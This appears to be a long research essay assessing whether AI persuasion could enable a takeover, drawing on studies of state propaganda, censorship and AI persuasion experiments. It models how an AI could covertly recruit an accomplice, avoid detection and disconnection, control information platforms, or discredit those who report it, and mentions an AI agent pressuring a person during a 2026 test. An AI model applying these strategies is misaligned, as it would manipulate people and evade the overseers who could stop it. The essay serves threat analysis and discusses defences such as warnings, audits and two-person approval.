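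Goebbels was wrong about how his party took office, because Hitler gained control of the radio as a result of taking power. The Nazis grew from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 while the government used its near-total control of radio, the most modern medium of its day, against them. That control could slow their rise during an economic depression but could not stop it. Their vote had fallen to 33.1% by the time President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, after negotiations with a former chancellor who hoped to restrain Hitler.

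Radio helped the Nazis more once their broadcasts began. Adena and colleagues estimate that it accounted for 58% of the people who joined the party in the first two months. Some may have joined to be on the winning side, which the broadcasts made easier to identify, so this figure is weaker evidence of changed convictions than its size suggests.

### Audiences that already disagree

German elections no longer measured opinion after 1933, so for the later 1930s Adena and colleagues measured it through acts that ordinary Germans could choose to commit or avoid. These were antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and denunciations, which led to many of the deportations of Jews before 1942. Cities with a radio signal one standard deviation stronger deported 21% more Jews and sent 22% more letters on average.

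This average combines opposite effects in different places. For cities that had Jewish communities in the fourteenth century, the researchers measured older hostility to Jews by whether residents had attacked those communities during the Black Death. In cities where they had, the effect of radio was about three times the national average. In cities where they had not, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

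Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. The drop in hostile acts is also evidence that the broadcasts changed opinions. If people had only learned from them what the regime would allow, the broadcasts might have had no effect in some cities, but they should not have reduced hostile acts anywhere.

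A medieval massacre is a remote measure of what people believed six centuries later, but the researchers also found that radio had a larger effect in places that had voted more heavily for an antisemitic party in 1924. This supports their claim that propaganda worked best on people who were ready to believe it.

*Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) found a similar pattern in Ukraine. Russian television signals cross the border, and the terrain lets some Ukrainian settlements receive them clearly while their neighbours get nothing. In the 2014 elections, just after Russia annexed Crimea, access to Russian television made people who had previously supported pro-Russian candidates more likely to do so again. It either had no effect on people hostile to Russia or drove them further away. Survey answers showed that the broadcasts had changed attitudes rather than only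 bringing existing supporters to the polls.

Pro-Russian politicians gained overall because the border region had long supported them. The same broadcasts could have lost them votes elsewhere. Suppose that a broadcast raises support by 5 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 3 points among everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) The average effect is then

where 70% are sympathisers: 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 3 = +2.6 points;
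where 30% are sympathisers: 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6 points.

An AI might do better than a state here. A radio station broadcasts the same speech to everyone, while an AI can answer each person's objections and avoid subjects that would offend them. In the experiments on British policy and the American election, AI was especially persuasive with people who started out opposed, in contrast to the backlash in Germany and Ukraine.

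However, British policy is a much milder subject than ethnic hatred or foreign annexation. A Ukrainian who despised the Russian government would also probably not volunteer to chat with its AI.

### Radio and the genocide in Rwanda

The most extreme claims for the power of propaganda concern the Rwandan genocide, in which Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority between April and July 1994. The radio station RTLM, which allies of the extremists had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. An international court later convicted the station's founders.

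Rwanda is so hilly that radio reception varied sharply over short distances, which allowed Yanagizawa-Drott to compare villages. He measured participation by the number of people whom Rwandan courts prosecuted for genocidal violence. There were about 77,000 cases involving militias and other organised groups, and 432,000 involving other individuals. Participation was 12% to 13% higher where radio coverage was one standard deviation greater. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the much less extreme state station, made no difference.

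Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the prosecuted participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. The share was 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence. Most of the effect on militias came from villages influencing their neighbours. An estimated 6,000 militia members took part because their own village could receive the station, and another 16,000 because villages within ten kilometres could. Interviews with killers suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others.

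Straus had earlier disputed the popular image of a "radio machete" that turned ordinary listeners into killers, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. The genocide took place across the whole country, including areas that RTLM's two transmitters probably did not reach. Most of the killing took place in April, but the station's most inflammatory surviving broadcasts mostly date from mid-May or later. Straus also surveyed 210 imprisoned perpetrators. Of the 176 who answered a question about whether the radio had led them to take part, about 85% said no. Nobody named the radio as their main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

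Straus acknowledges that each piece of this evidence has weaknesses. Prisoners may lie about their motives, and many broadcasts from April have not survived. Despite their apparent disagreement, both accounts describe a station that influenced a minority of committed people, who recruited the rest face to face. The share of prisoners who said radio had led them to attack, 15%, is also close to Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%, although the two figures measure different things.

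The researcher Danning makes a more technical objection in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for the website of FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Danning points out that reception in an area does not show how many people there listened. Rwandans often gathered wherever the signal was good, so nearly everyone in a village might hear a station that reached only a fifth of its land. Danning also removed reception from the statistical model and found that the model predicted the level of violence in each area almost as well without it.

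This weakens confidence in the 51,000 figure but does not show that the effect was zero. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make an effect look smaller than it was. A cause that accounts for a tenth of the violence may also add little to predictions if poverty, local politics and the course of the war explain most of the differences between areas. Even if the estimate is right, about nine in ten of those prosecuted would have taken part without RTLM.

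Part of the station's influence also came from the authorities' backing. Listeners heard in its broadcasts that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property. Straus's interviewees likewise said they learned from the radio who held power and what the authorities wanted. An AI could write equally hateful speeches, but it could not offer protection from the police unless it controlled them. It could pretend to speak for a government, as in Linch's example of the generals who each believe that the others support a coup, but people would have to keep believing the lie until enough of them had acted on it to make it true.

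### Censorship and distraction

A government that controls media channels can choose which subjects people hear about, as well as what it tells them. *Priming for War* (La Lova, 2025), for instance, examines how Russian state television gave Ukraine more prominence in the years before the full-scale invasion. A government can also use this control to prevent coverage of a subject or a rival.

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studied Russia's 1999 parliamentary election by comparing areas that could and could not receive the only national television channel independent of the government. The channel reduced the government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points. That is three times what Nazi radio gained for Hitler's party in March 1933, so a government may benefit more from closing one hostile channel than from improving its own speeches.

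Censorship works only partly by blocking sources, according to an experiment in China described in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019). Chen and Yang recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random selection of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the government's internet controls. Nearly half never used the tools. Fewer than 5% of the students who got no further encouragement read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the study by the research centre Stanford SCCEI.

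For the first four months, some students also received newsletters about foreign websites and small payments for answering news quizzes. Their time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had ignored foreign news mainly because they underestimated its value, since fear of the government or a fixed lack of interest would not explain the lasting change.

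The reading changed their opinions. By the end, the newly exposed students reported 21.3% less trust in the Chinese government than students without access did, expected slower economic growth, and were more likely to plan to study abroad. But they were no more likely to plan to protest. News spread slowly between students. If one student learned about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more students had free access, but that if every student received both access and the encouragement, nearly all of them would learn the censored news.

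Four months of quizzes and newsletters changed attitudes that free access alone had not, and an AI trying to undermine a censor could provide such encouragement cheaply. But it would first have to reach people who were not looking for it, on networks that the government controls. An AI that did the censoring would have a much easier task, because most of its users would never search for what it left out.

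Even when a government writes to its citizens, it may not be trying to change their minds. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) examined emails leaked from the propaganda office of a district in Jiangxi province. The emails contained 43,757 fabricated posts, more than 99% of which came from government offices, including the tax bureau and the district court. They found no sign that anyone had been paid 50 cents a post, although journalists and scholars had long believed that China paid people this amount to argue with its critics online.

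About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and almost none argued with anybody. The posts came in bursts, often when the authorities feared unrest. On the day of deadly riots in Xinjiang, the district reported to its superiors creating hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the aim was to change the subject. This fits their earlier finding that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism but remove discussion that could lead to street protests.

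King and colleagues estimate from the leaked material that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year, or 1.2 million a day. They found no bots, so officials must have written the posts by hand. An AI could do that work for a tiny fraction of the cost, and it would not need to be more persuasive than the officials. But the researchers studied what the government posted and did not measure whether it distracted readers. More posts might draw more attention away from a dangerous subject, or readers might learn to scroll past them.

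### Influence operations abroad

A state that tries to influence people in another country usually loses most of these advantages. It cannot close the other country's newspapers or arrest its journalists. If the operation is covert, the state must also hide its involvement, so its messages cannot carry the government's authority as RTLM's broadcasts did.

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, none of which had gained a real audience or scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far such operations spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

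Tadepalli considers this strong evidence against AI persuasion, because the people behind these operations were highly motivated and unscrupulous. It is good evidence that fluent text does not attract readers by itself. But the five operations used models from 2024 or earlier, which were less persuasive than those that later beat the debaters. OpenAI can also report only the operations that it detects on its own models, and it would be less likely to detect a skilful one that passed for a group of ordinary citizens.

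Tadepalli gives a more recent example from a commercial dispute. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but nobody measured their effect.

Russian television in Ukraine shows that foreign propaganda can work when it has an audience. Some Ukrainians near the border already watched Russian channels, and many of them were sympathetic to Russia. A new account with no followers has neither advantage, however well its AI writes. Most of the text-message campaigns in the American midterms also failed because too few people paid attention to them.

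### What it would take to match a state

Suppose first that an AI has persuasive skill and nothing else. It may already write better messages than a propaganda ministry, since it can reply to each reader and has beaten champion debaters. But the studies of broadcasting measure effects on whole populations, so the AI would have to reach a large part of a population to match them. To move public opinion by 2.9 points, the amount by which radio raised the Nazi vote in 1933, an AI with a 12.9-point effect per conversation would have to talk to

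2.9 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 22% of the population.

That is about 13 times the 1.7% of voters who replied to a campaign's chatbot in Tadepalli's example. If the effect were only 2 to 3 points, as in the American presidential race, the AI would need to talk to nearly everyone.

A state could try to prevent this by blocking the AI, prosecuting people who used it, or flooding the same networks with its own AI's messages. An AI could therefore be more persuasive than every propaganda ministry and still lose to a state able to disconnect it.

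If the AI also controlled the systems through which most people get their information, such as search engines, news feeds and chatbots, it could distribute its own messages and censor others. It would also have a form of surveillance, because people reveal their opinions in what they ask. It could use this to show hostile users something harmless instead of propaganda that might backfire. The behavior of the Beijing students suggests that most people would not look for the censored information.

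An AI in this position could match or exceed a modern state's control of information, and it could probably decide many close elections. The record of states gives less reason to think the AI could make a population believe anything it liked. The Weimar government kept the Nazis off the air for years and still lost millions of voters to them, in part because broadcasts could not hide mass unemployment from people who had lost their jobs. Even with sole control of the radio, the Nazis won less than half the vote in March 1933, and they relied on arrests and violence to finish taking control. An AI that wanted to punish dissenters would need police or soldiers who obeyed it.

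Control of information systems is also a lot of power to assume an AI has at the start. Tadepalli sets aside the case of an AI that runs a platform, because the experiments on persuasion test only what an AI can do by talking to people. Anyone who argues that an AI running a platform could dominate a country has to explain how it came to run the platform, and why the engineers and owners who could remove it would leave it there.

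## Comparison with humanity's combined resistance

Humanity's combined resistance can mean the resistance of eight billion individuals, each of whom may ignore an AI's message, disbelieve it, or agree with it and do nothing. It can also mean what people do together once someone notices the manipulation. Journalists expose it, opponents answer it, institutions demand proof of who is speaking, courts punish those responsible, and engineers disconnect the AI.

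An AI could overcome people's resistance one by one and still provoke an organised response. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment, for example, AI changed minds on Reddit for four months, but the experiment drew complaints and legal demands once it became known.

### Persuading the world to disarm

On page 89 of his book, Bostrom imagines a propaganda campaign that persuades most people in other nations to disarm voluntarily. This would be about the greatest success a persuader could have. If the campaign aimed to benefit everybody, for instance by replacing arms races with a fair world government, Bostrom is not sure there would be a good moral objection to it.

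Persuasion experiments can make this look easy. Suppose that 20% of a country's people support disarmament at first (an invented number). When Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI on British policy, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after one conversation. If every conversation about disarmament converted 48% of the remaining opponents, support would be

after one conversation: 20 + 0.48 × 80 ≈ 58%;
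after two: 58 + 0.48 × 42 ≈ 78%;
after three: 78 + 0.48 × 22 ≈ 89%.

The calculation greatly overstates what the AI could achieve. People who still disagree after one conversation are probably more stubborn than those who gave in, so a second conversation should convert fewer of them. Most of the AI's effect on British policy opinions had also faded within ten months, and dismantling an arsenal could take longer. Finally, people risk nothing by agreeing with a policy on a survey, but a country that gives up its weapons could lose its independence.

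Disarmament also requires each nation to believe that the others will disarm. Bostrom's book gives two examples of how hard that is. In 1946 the United States offered to put its nuclear weapons under an international agency where no country would have a veto. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology so that both superpowers could protect themselves. Mikhail Gorbachev thought it was a trick, and Bostrom observes that the proposal failed because of this mistrust, whether or not Reagan was sincere.

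An AI's campaign would meet the same suspicion, with better reason, if it came from a power that already had an overwhelming lead. The campaign would also have to persuade the people who control the weapons. In a dictatorship, the government could keep all its missiles even if most of the population favoured disarmament.

Bostrom's example can't support the claim that persuasion would give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, because the power he imagines is so far ahead technologically that it would have this advantage before its campaign began.

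### Why people are hard to persuade

People can learn much from each other, but a speaker may gain by misleading them. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue that if people believed everything they heard, others would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and communication would not have lasted. Since people communicate constantly, they must be able to judge whom and what to trust well enough to benefit on average. Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms that do this "epistemic vigilance", and think they probably evolved alongside human communication.

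Some psychologists hold that people believe first and doubt later. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal indicating whether it was true. When distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants did not accept them automatically.

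If vigilance rises with the stakes, it should be harder to persuade people to disarm than to change their minds about an obscure policy. Most persuasion experiments would then underestimate how strongly people would resist a takeover. But people would also be least careful with claims that seem unimportant, and an AI could build its case from many of those.

Vigilance also affects what speakers dare to say. Sperber and colleagues compare conversation to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide because everybody is watching where they are going. A later paper, *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013), argues that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of their listeners' vigilance. This restraint may be weaker for an AI. A person caught lying can lose a reputation built over decades, but an AI with a thousand anonymous accounts can abandon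 one and keep using the rest.

More generally, the evolutionary argument implies that people's defences worked well enough against other people, but it does not show that they would work against a speaker far more capable than any human.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the idea of vigilance into a book, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, draw on it to explain why AI had so little visible effect on the elections of 2024. They argue that most mass persuasion fails when it conflicts with people's incentives, preferences or values. For example, campaigns telling people to stop smoking achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes.

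Repetition does not seem to solve the problem. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which 1.7 million American voters were shown an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news and that their more common mistake is to doubt true news. This scepticism makes people harder to fool, but it could also help an AI trying to make them disbelieve a warning.

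Mass persuasion sometimes works very quickly. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed the news almost at once because sources they trusted all reported it. Simon and Altay report a survey in which only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news, but Simon and Altay expect AI to gain some of the trust that people give experts as it becomes more accurate. An AI with that kind of trust would meet much less resistance than today's chatbots do.

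Simon returned to the subject in September 2026, after the newer models had beaten human experts, and argued that shifting people's existing views was even harder than getting their attention.

### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

A chatbot that people already use has their attention, so it is a good way to test Simon's view. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built such a chatbot with web search, voice and the other features of popular assistants, and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

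For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers translated the results into votes on an imaginary proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the secret persuasion had a barely detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

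Lack of opportunity was part of the reason. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the users in its group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject came up, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

More exposure did not increase the effect either. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered many natural openings for the subject later received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. This is evidence against the idea that the effects of small nudges from a familiar assistant would steadily add up.

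Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that more forceful persuasion would drive a company's customers away. Their evidence is weak, because these users trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages.

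The experiment does not show how persuasive a determined AI could be. The researchers told their chatbot to hold back and had not trained it to persuade. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. An AI with its own plan could, for example, wait until someone had just lost a job and then argue at length.

### How an AI might get around resistance

People are much worse at judging individual claims than the theory of vigilance might suggest. In the experiments against debaters, participants could barely tell when their partner gave them false information. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that whether a persuasive AI's claims are true will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

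Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it much less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policy that moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points. Almost 95% of the participants who saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

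Earlier studies disagree about whether people are less influenced by a source when they know it is an AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which participants judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI, especially if the alternative was a human expert. In another, people thought less of an adviser after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

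People may even be less guarded with an AI, like the participants in Tomaino's experiments who argued less with one. Many of those asked about AI said it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Thinking harder about who might have fixed it would have given them a good reason to argue more.

Warnings about an AI's motives work better than labels. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short notice saying that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The notice reduced the change in their opinions by 48%. Also telling participants which way the AI would argue had no detectable further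 effect.

An accusation of political bias has a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Those participants argued back more, and the chatbot changed their beliefs 28% less. But the chatbot was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the accusation made accurate information less persuasive. An AI could make the same accusation against fact-checkers, or against a rival AI that was exposing it.

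Both kinds of warning left more than a third of the effect in place. They also require someone to know that a warning is needed and to deliver it before the conversation starts.

### Reliance on AI advisers and companions

Many people now go to an AI for advice, so it doesn't have to work to get their attention. They seldom ask about politics. In one week of September 2026, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But people do consult AI about relationships, health and work, and an AI seeking power might gain more from influencing an official's career than their vote.

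In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasion in this kind of advice by simulating 6,000 conversations between five AI models and users with everyday questions. All but three of the 7,657 AI replies they examined contained at least one persuasive technique, including replies from models that had not been told to persuade.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was an appeal to logic, and the list also included encouragement and evidence. By the same standard, 63% of popular human answers on Reddit were persuasive. The users were simulated, so the study could not measure whether anybody changed their mind. The study is mainly relevant to detection, because if nearly all advice contains some persuasion, a user will find it hard to tell when an AI is steering them on purpose.

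Companionship with an AI may make people less willing to stop using it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long randomised trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3,500 people talked to AIs that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. Participants came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less. They became most attached to AIs that sought a relationship moderately. Emotional conversations gave them no lasting psychological or social benefit.

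This is evidence that an AI can keep people coming back for reasons other than their own enjoyment. The results concern attachment and wellbeing, so they leave open whether people would also do what the AI asked. Gausen also reports experiments in which 16,000 people played games of deception and had an incentive to withhold information from an AI. The AI was still better than humans at getting secrets out of them. A motive to resist is therefore not always enough, at least when little is at stake outside the game.

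### Whether resistance adds up

Even a thousand people who refuse an AI do not protect the next person unless they warn others. When people do warn each other, a single alert person can protect everyone else, so the population's resistance depends less on the average person's vigilance than on whether somebody notices the manipulation, whether others believe them, and what happens next.

Suppose that an AI approaches people one at a time with a request they would normally refuse. It persuades half of them, and one in ten of the people who refuse reports the attempt publicly. The chance that any one conversation leads to a report is

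0.5 × 0.1 = 5%.

As an invented example, suppose an AI persuades 50% of the people it approaches, and each conversation has a 5% chance of being reported. On average, the AI will hold 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 conversations up to and including the first one reported, and will persuade 10 people. What it can do after that depends on how others respond. If they issue a warning that cuts its success by 48%, a figure from Orchinik and Rand's experiments, it will persuade 26% of the people it approaches instead of 50%.

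| Response to the first report | Chance of persuading the next person | Average number persuaded out of 100 people | Average number persuaded out of 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because people do not warn each other | 50% | 50 | 500,000 |
| Everyone receives a warning | 26% | 31 | 260,000 |
| Engineers disconnect the AI | 0% | 10 | 10 |

A warning roughly halves the number of people the AI persuades in a large population, which still leaves it with 260,000 supporters. Disconnection limits it to about 10 people, regardless of how many it was trying to reach.

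A more skilled AI persuades more people and leaves fewer to report it. If it persuaded 95% of people, it would hold an average of 200 conversations before the first report and persuade 190 people. To persuade about a million people before the first report, it could be refused only once in every 100,000 conversations, which is a far higher standard than outperforming every human persuader.

The AI could do much better by talking to people simultaneously. If engineers took a day to disconnect it, a million copies could first hold 48 million half-hour conversations and persuade 24 million people. But those conversations would also produce about 2.4 million reports, which would be difficult to ignore. This approach could succeed if the AI needed people to do one irreversible thing that day, but it would be less useful if the AI needed their support the following month, after they had heard the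 warnings.

The example also assumes that people believe the first report and that someone has the power to act on it. An AI might discredit the person who made the report, or persuade the officials who would have to respond. Disconnecting the AI would be harder if copies were running on many companies' computers, or if hospitals and banks depended on it. Contact between people can also help a manipulator, as it did in Rwanda, where the radio's influence spread from villages to their neighbours.

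Above all, people can report only what they notice. Individual users of the secretly persuasive chatbot had little to complain about, and the difference became clear only when the researchers compared whole groups. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly put the same questions to a chatbot and look for changes in its answers. This would catch a company that had quietly changed its chatbot's instructions for everyone, but an AI that recognised the auditors or manipulated only a few users would be much harder to catch.

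Other defences can work even if nobody notices the manipulation, because they can keep an AI from getting the account it needs to reach a platform's users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms already use authentication and verification to control who can contact whom, and they expect these controls to become stricter as AI becomes more powerful.

### Which takeover plans depend on mass consent

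As of late 2026, no AI has come close to overcoming humanity's combined resistance in either sense. Even in favourable experiments, about half of the people who initially disagreed still did afterwards, and organised defences have barely been tested by a serious attempt.

How much humanity's combined resistance matters depends on the AI's plan. Voluntary disarmament requires most people in every armed country to agree, and to keep agreeing until the weapons are gone. An AI that hoped to rule through popularity would need their support for even longer. Anyone arguing that an AI could take over in either of these ways has to show that it could overcome both individual resistance and the organised response.

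Some plans need only a few accomplices, so most of the public is irrelevant to them. Others need people's inattention rather than their agreement, as when Chinese officials filled social media with cheerful posts to draw attention away from unrest. The failure of mass persuasion is not much evidence that either kind of plan would fail.

The organised response is harder to avoid, because even an AI that needs just one accomplice may fail if the first person it approaches reports it and others act in time. But the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario would have to prevent this only until it was strong enough not to need secrecy.

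## When persuading a few people would be enough

An AI that needs only one accomplice may succeed even if millions of people refuse to help it. Most persuasion experiments measure the average effect on participants, but this AI only has to persuade the most persuadable person who could do the job. If any of a company's 5,000 employees could give it a password, one careless employee could do so even if the other 4,999 were careful.

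Population-wide baselines are the wrong test for a plan that needs help from only a few people. An AI could find that help while persuading far fewer people than an advertising campaign or a state broadcaster does.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that one "pliable accomplice" would probably be enough to see an AI through its period of secret preparation, after which it would have machines of its own (p. 99). He retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in which an AI invents microscopic machinery and orders the components from commercial laboratories (p. 98). The AI can then pay, blackmail or fool someone into receiving the components and combining them. Bostrom admits that this step takes only ordinary human skill, of a sort "on display every day all over the world".

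If ordinary skill is enough to recruit a helper, the AI's manipulation is not superhuman, and the plan depends on its other abilities. A human con artist could recruit the same helper but would have no new machinery for the helper to assemble. The scenario is mainly an argument about superhuman technology research, in which manipulation is a minor step that would be hard to prevent.

The AI might not have to manipulate its helper. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to show them that it serves their interests, and that this is easiest when it really does. A freelancer might gladly handle a few parcels for a good fee. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes simple payment, so an AI that hired its helper might not count as a persuader. Hiding the purpose of the work would still be deception.

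Manipulation could matter more if, as Bostrom suggests, an AI with the superpowers of strategizing and social manipulation could use them to acquire the other four, at least if no intelligent opponent stood in its way. For instance, it might get engineers and investors to build what it could not yet design. But that would take years of skilled work from many people, which is much more to ask than one errand from a stranger.

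### The arithmetic of choosing targets

Suppose that each person an AI approaches has a 0.1% chance of agreeing to help, and that their answers are independent, so that one person's refusal does not make the next refusal more likely. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The chance that at least one of 5,000 people agrees is

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%.

A persuader who fails 999 times in 1,000 has an even chance of finding a helper after about 700 attempts, and is almost certain to find one if it can keep asking. Any debater or canvasser would be far more persuasive. At the prices Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid to recruit people and run their chatbot, 5,000 conversations would cost between about $12,000 and $18,000.

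The calculation fails if people refuse for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI's cover story can fool 1 person in 100, and a 90% chance that it has a flaw everyone will notice. Each person still has a 0.1% chance of agreeing, but 5,000 attempts together now have only about a 10% chance of success. Five million attempts with the same story would do no better, so the AI would have to invent new ones.

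Detection is a bigger problem for the AI. Suppose that the answers are independent again, but some of the people who refuse report the attempt, and the first report ends it. If the AI approaches people one at a time, its chance of success is roughly

chance of agreement ÷ (chance of agreement + chance of a report).

| Share of refusers who report the attempt | Chance of finding a helper before the first report |
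|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% |

If 1 in 100 refusers reports the AI, the search ends after 91 conversations on average, so having five million targets instead of 5,000 makes little difference. The AI could avoid this by approaching all 5,000 people at once. It would then almost certainly find its helper, but there would also be about 50 reports, and the helper would have to finish the job before anyone acted on them.

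Warnings do little to stop an AI that needs only one accomplice unless they lead people to report its attempts. The notice that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced the effect of political persuasion by 48%. If a warning reduced the 0.1% chance of success per attempt by the same proportion, an AI that made 5,000 attempts would still have a 93% chance of recruiting at least one person. A warning that could halve a mass movement's following would therefore barely hinder this AI. To bring the AI's chance below 5%, the warning would have to dissuade about 99% of the people who would otherwise agree.

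The people an AI could most easily persuade may be unable to do what it needs. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites people who damaged their lives after becoming deluded in conversations with chatbots as evidence that an AI could recruit followers. It acknowledges that these people are probably more mentally ill than average. One reader replied that the most useful recruits, such as engineers and security experts, seemed unusually resistant to becoming emotionally attached to an AI.

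That was only the reader's impression, but the number of people who could be useful to the AI matters a lot. If only 50 of the 5,000 could do what it wanted, its chance of recruiting at least one of those 50 would be 4.9%, compared with 99.3% if all 5,000 could, even if nobody reported anything.

### When only one person will do

Some plans depend on one particular official, such as the only person who can authorise a transfer or open a secure facility. With a single target, the 0.1% chance of success stays at 0.1%, and it would have to be 500 times as high to reach 50%. The AI can ask again, but someone who has refused once will probably refuse again for the same reasons, and may already have told a colleague. Bostrom's relative standard, high skill compared with the target's resistance, fits this case well.

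Organisations can make the AI much less likely to succeed by requiring a second person's approval. If either of two officials could act alone, the AI's chance would be about 0.2%. If both had to agree, and decided independently, it would be one in a million. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, similarly suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved.

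There is little direct evidence about how often an AI could persuade a particular person who had reason to refuse. In a few informal role-plays in the 2000s, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI, and some of the people playing its gatekeeper agreed to release it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent the institute was testing in July 2026 tried to pressure a real person. The person refused, and staff ended all the test runs within an hour of a security alert. Neither case measures how often an AI could persuade an official to grant a request with serious consequences.

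The LessWrong post argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the AI's most obvious targets. They already tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, may be biased in favour of something they helped create. Their companies' models also write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to a large part of the public. An AI that won over one such leader might therefore not need to persuade the public.

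However, a company's leader can be less powerful than this suggests. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only an AI company's leader account for just 8 or so of the 23 percentage points, mainly because the company's own government could notice the company becoming too powerful and stop it.

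These figures rest largely on gut estimates, and they assume that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. They therefore cover ambitious people using AI, but not an AI manipulating people for its own ends. But a government that can stop an ambitious executive can also stop one acting on an AI's advice, if the government notices.

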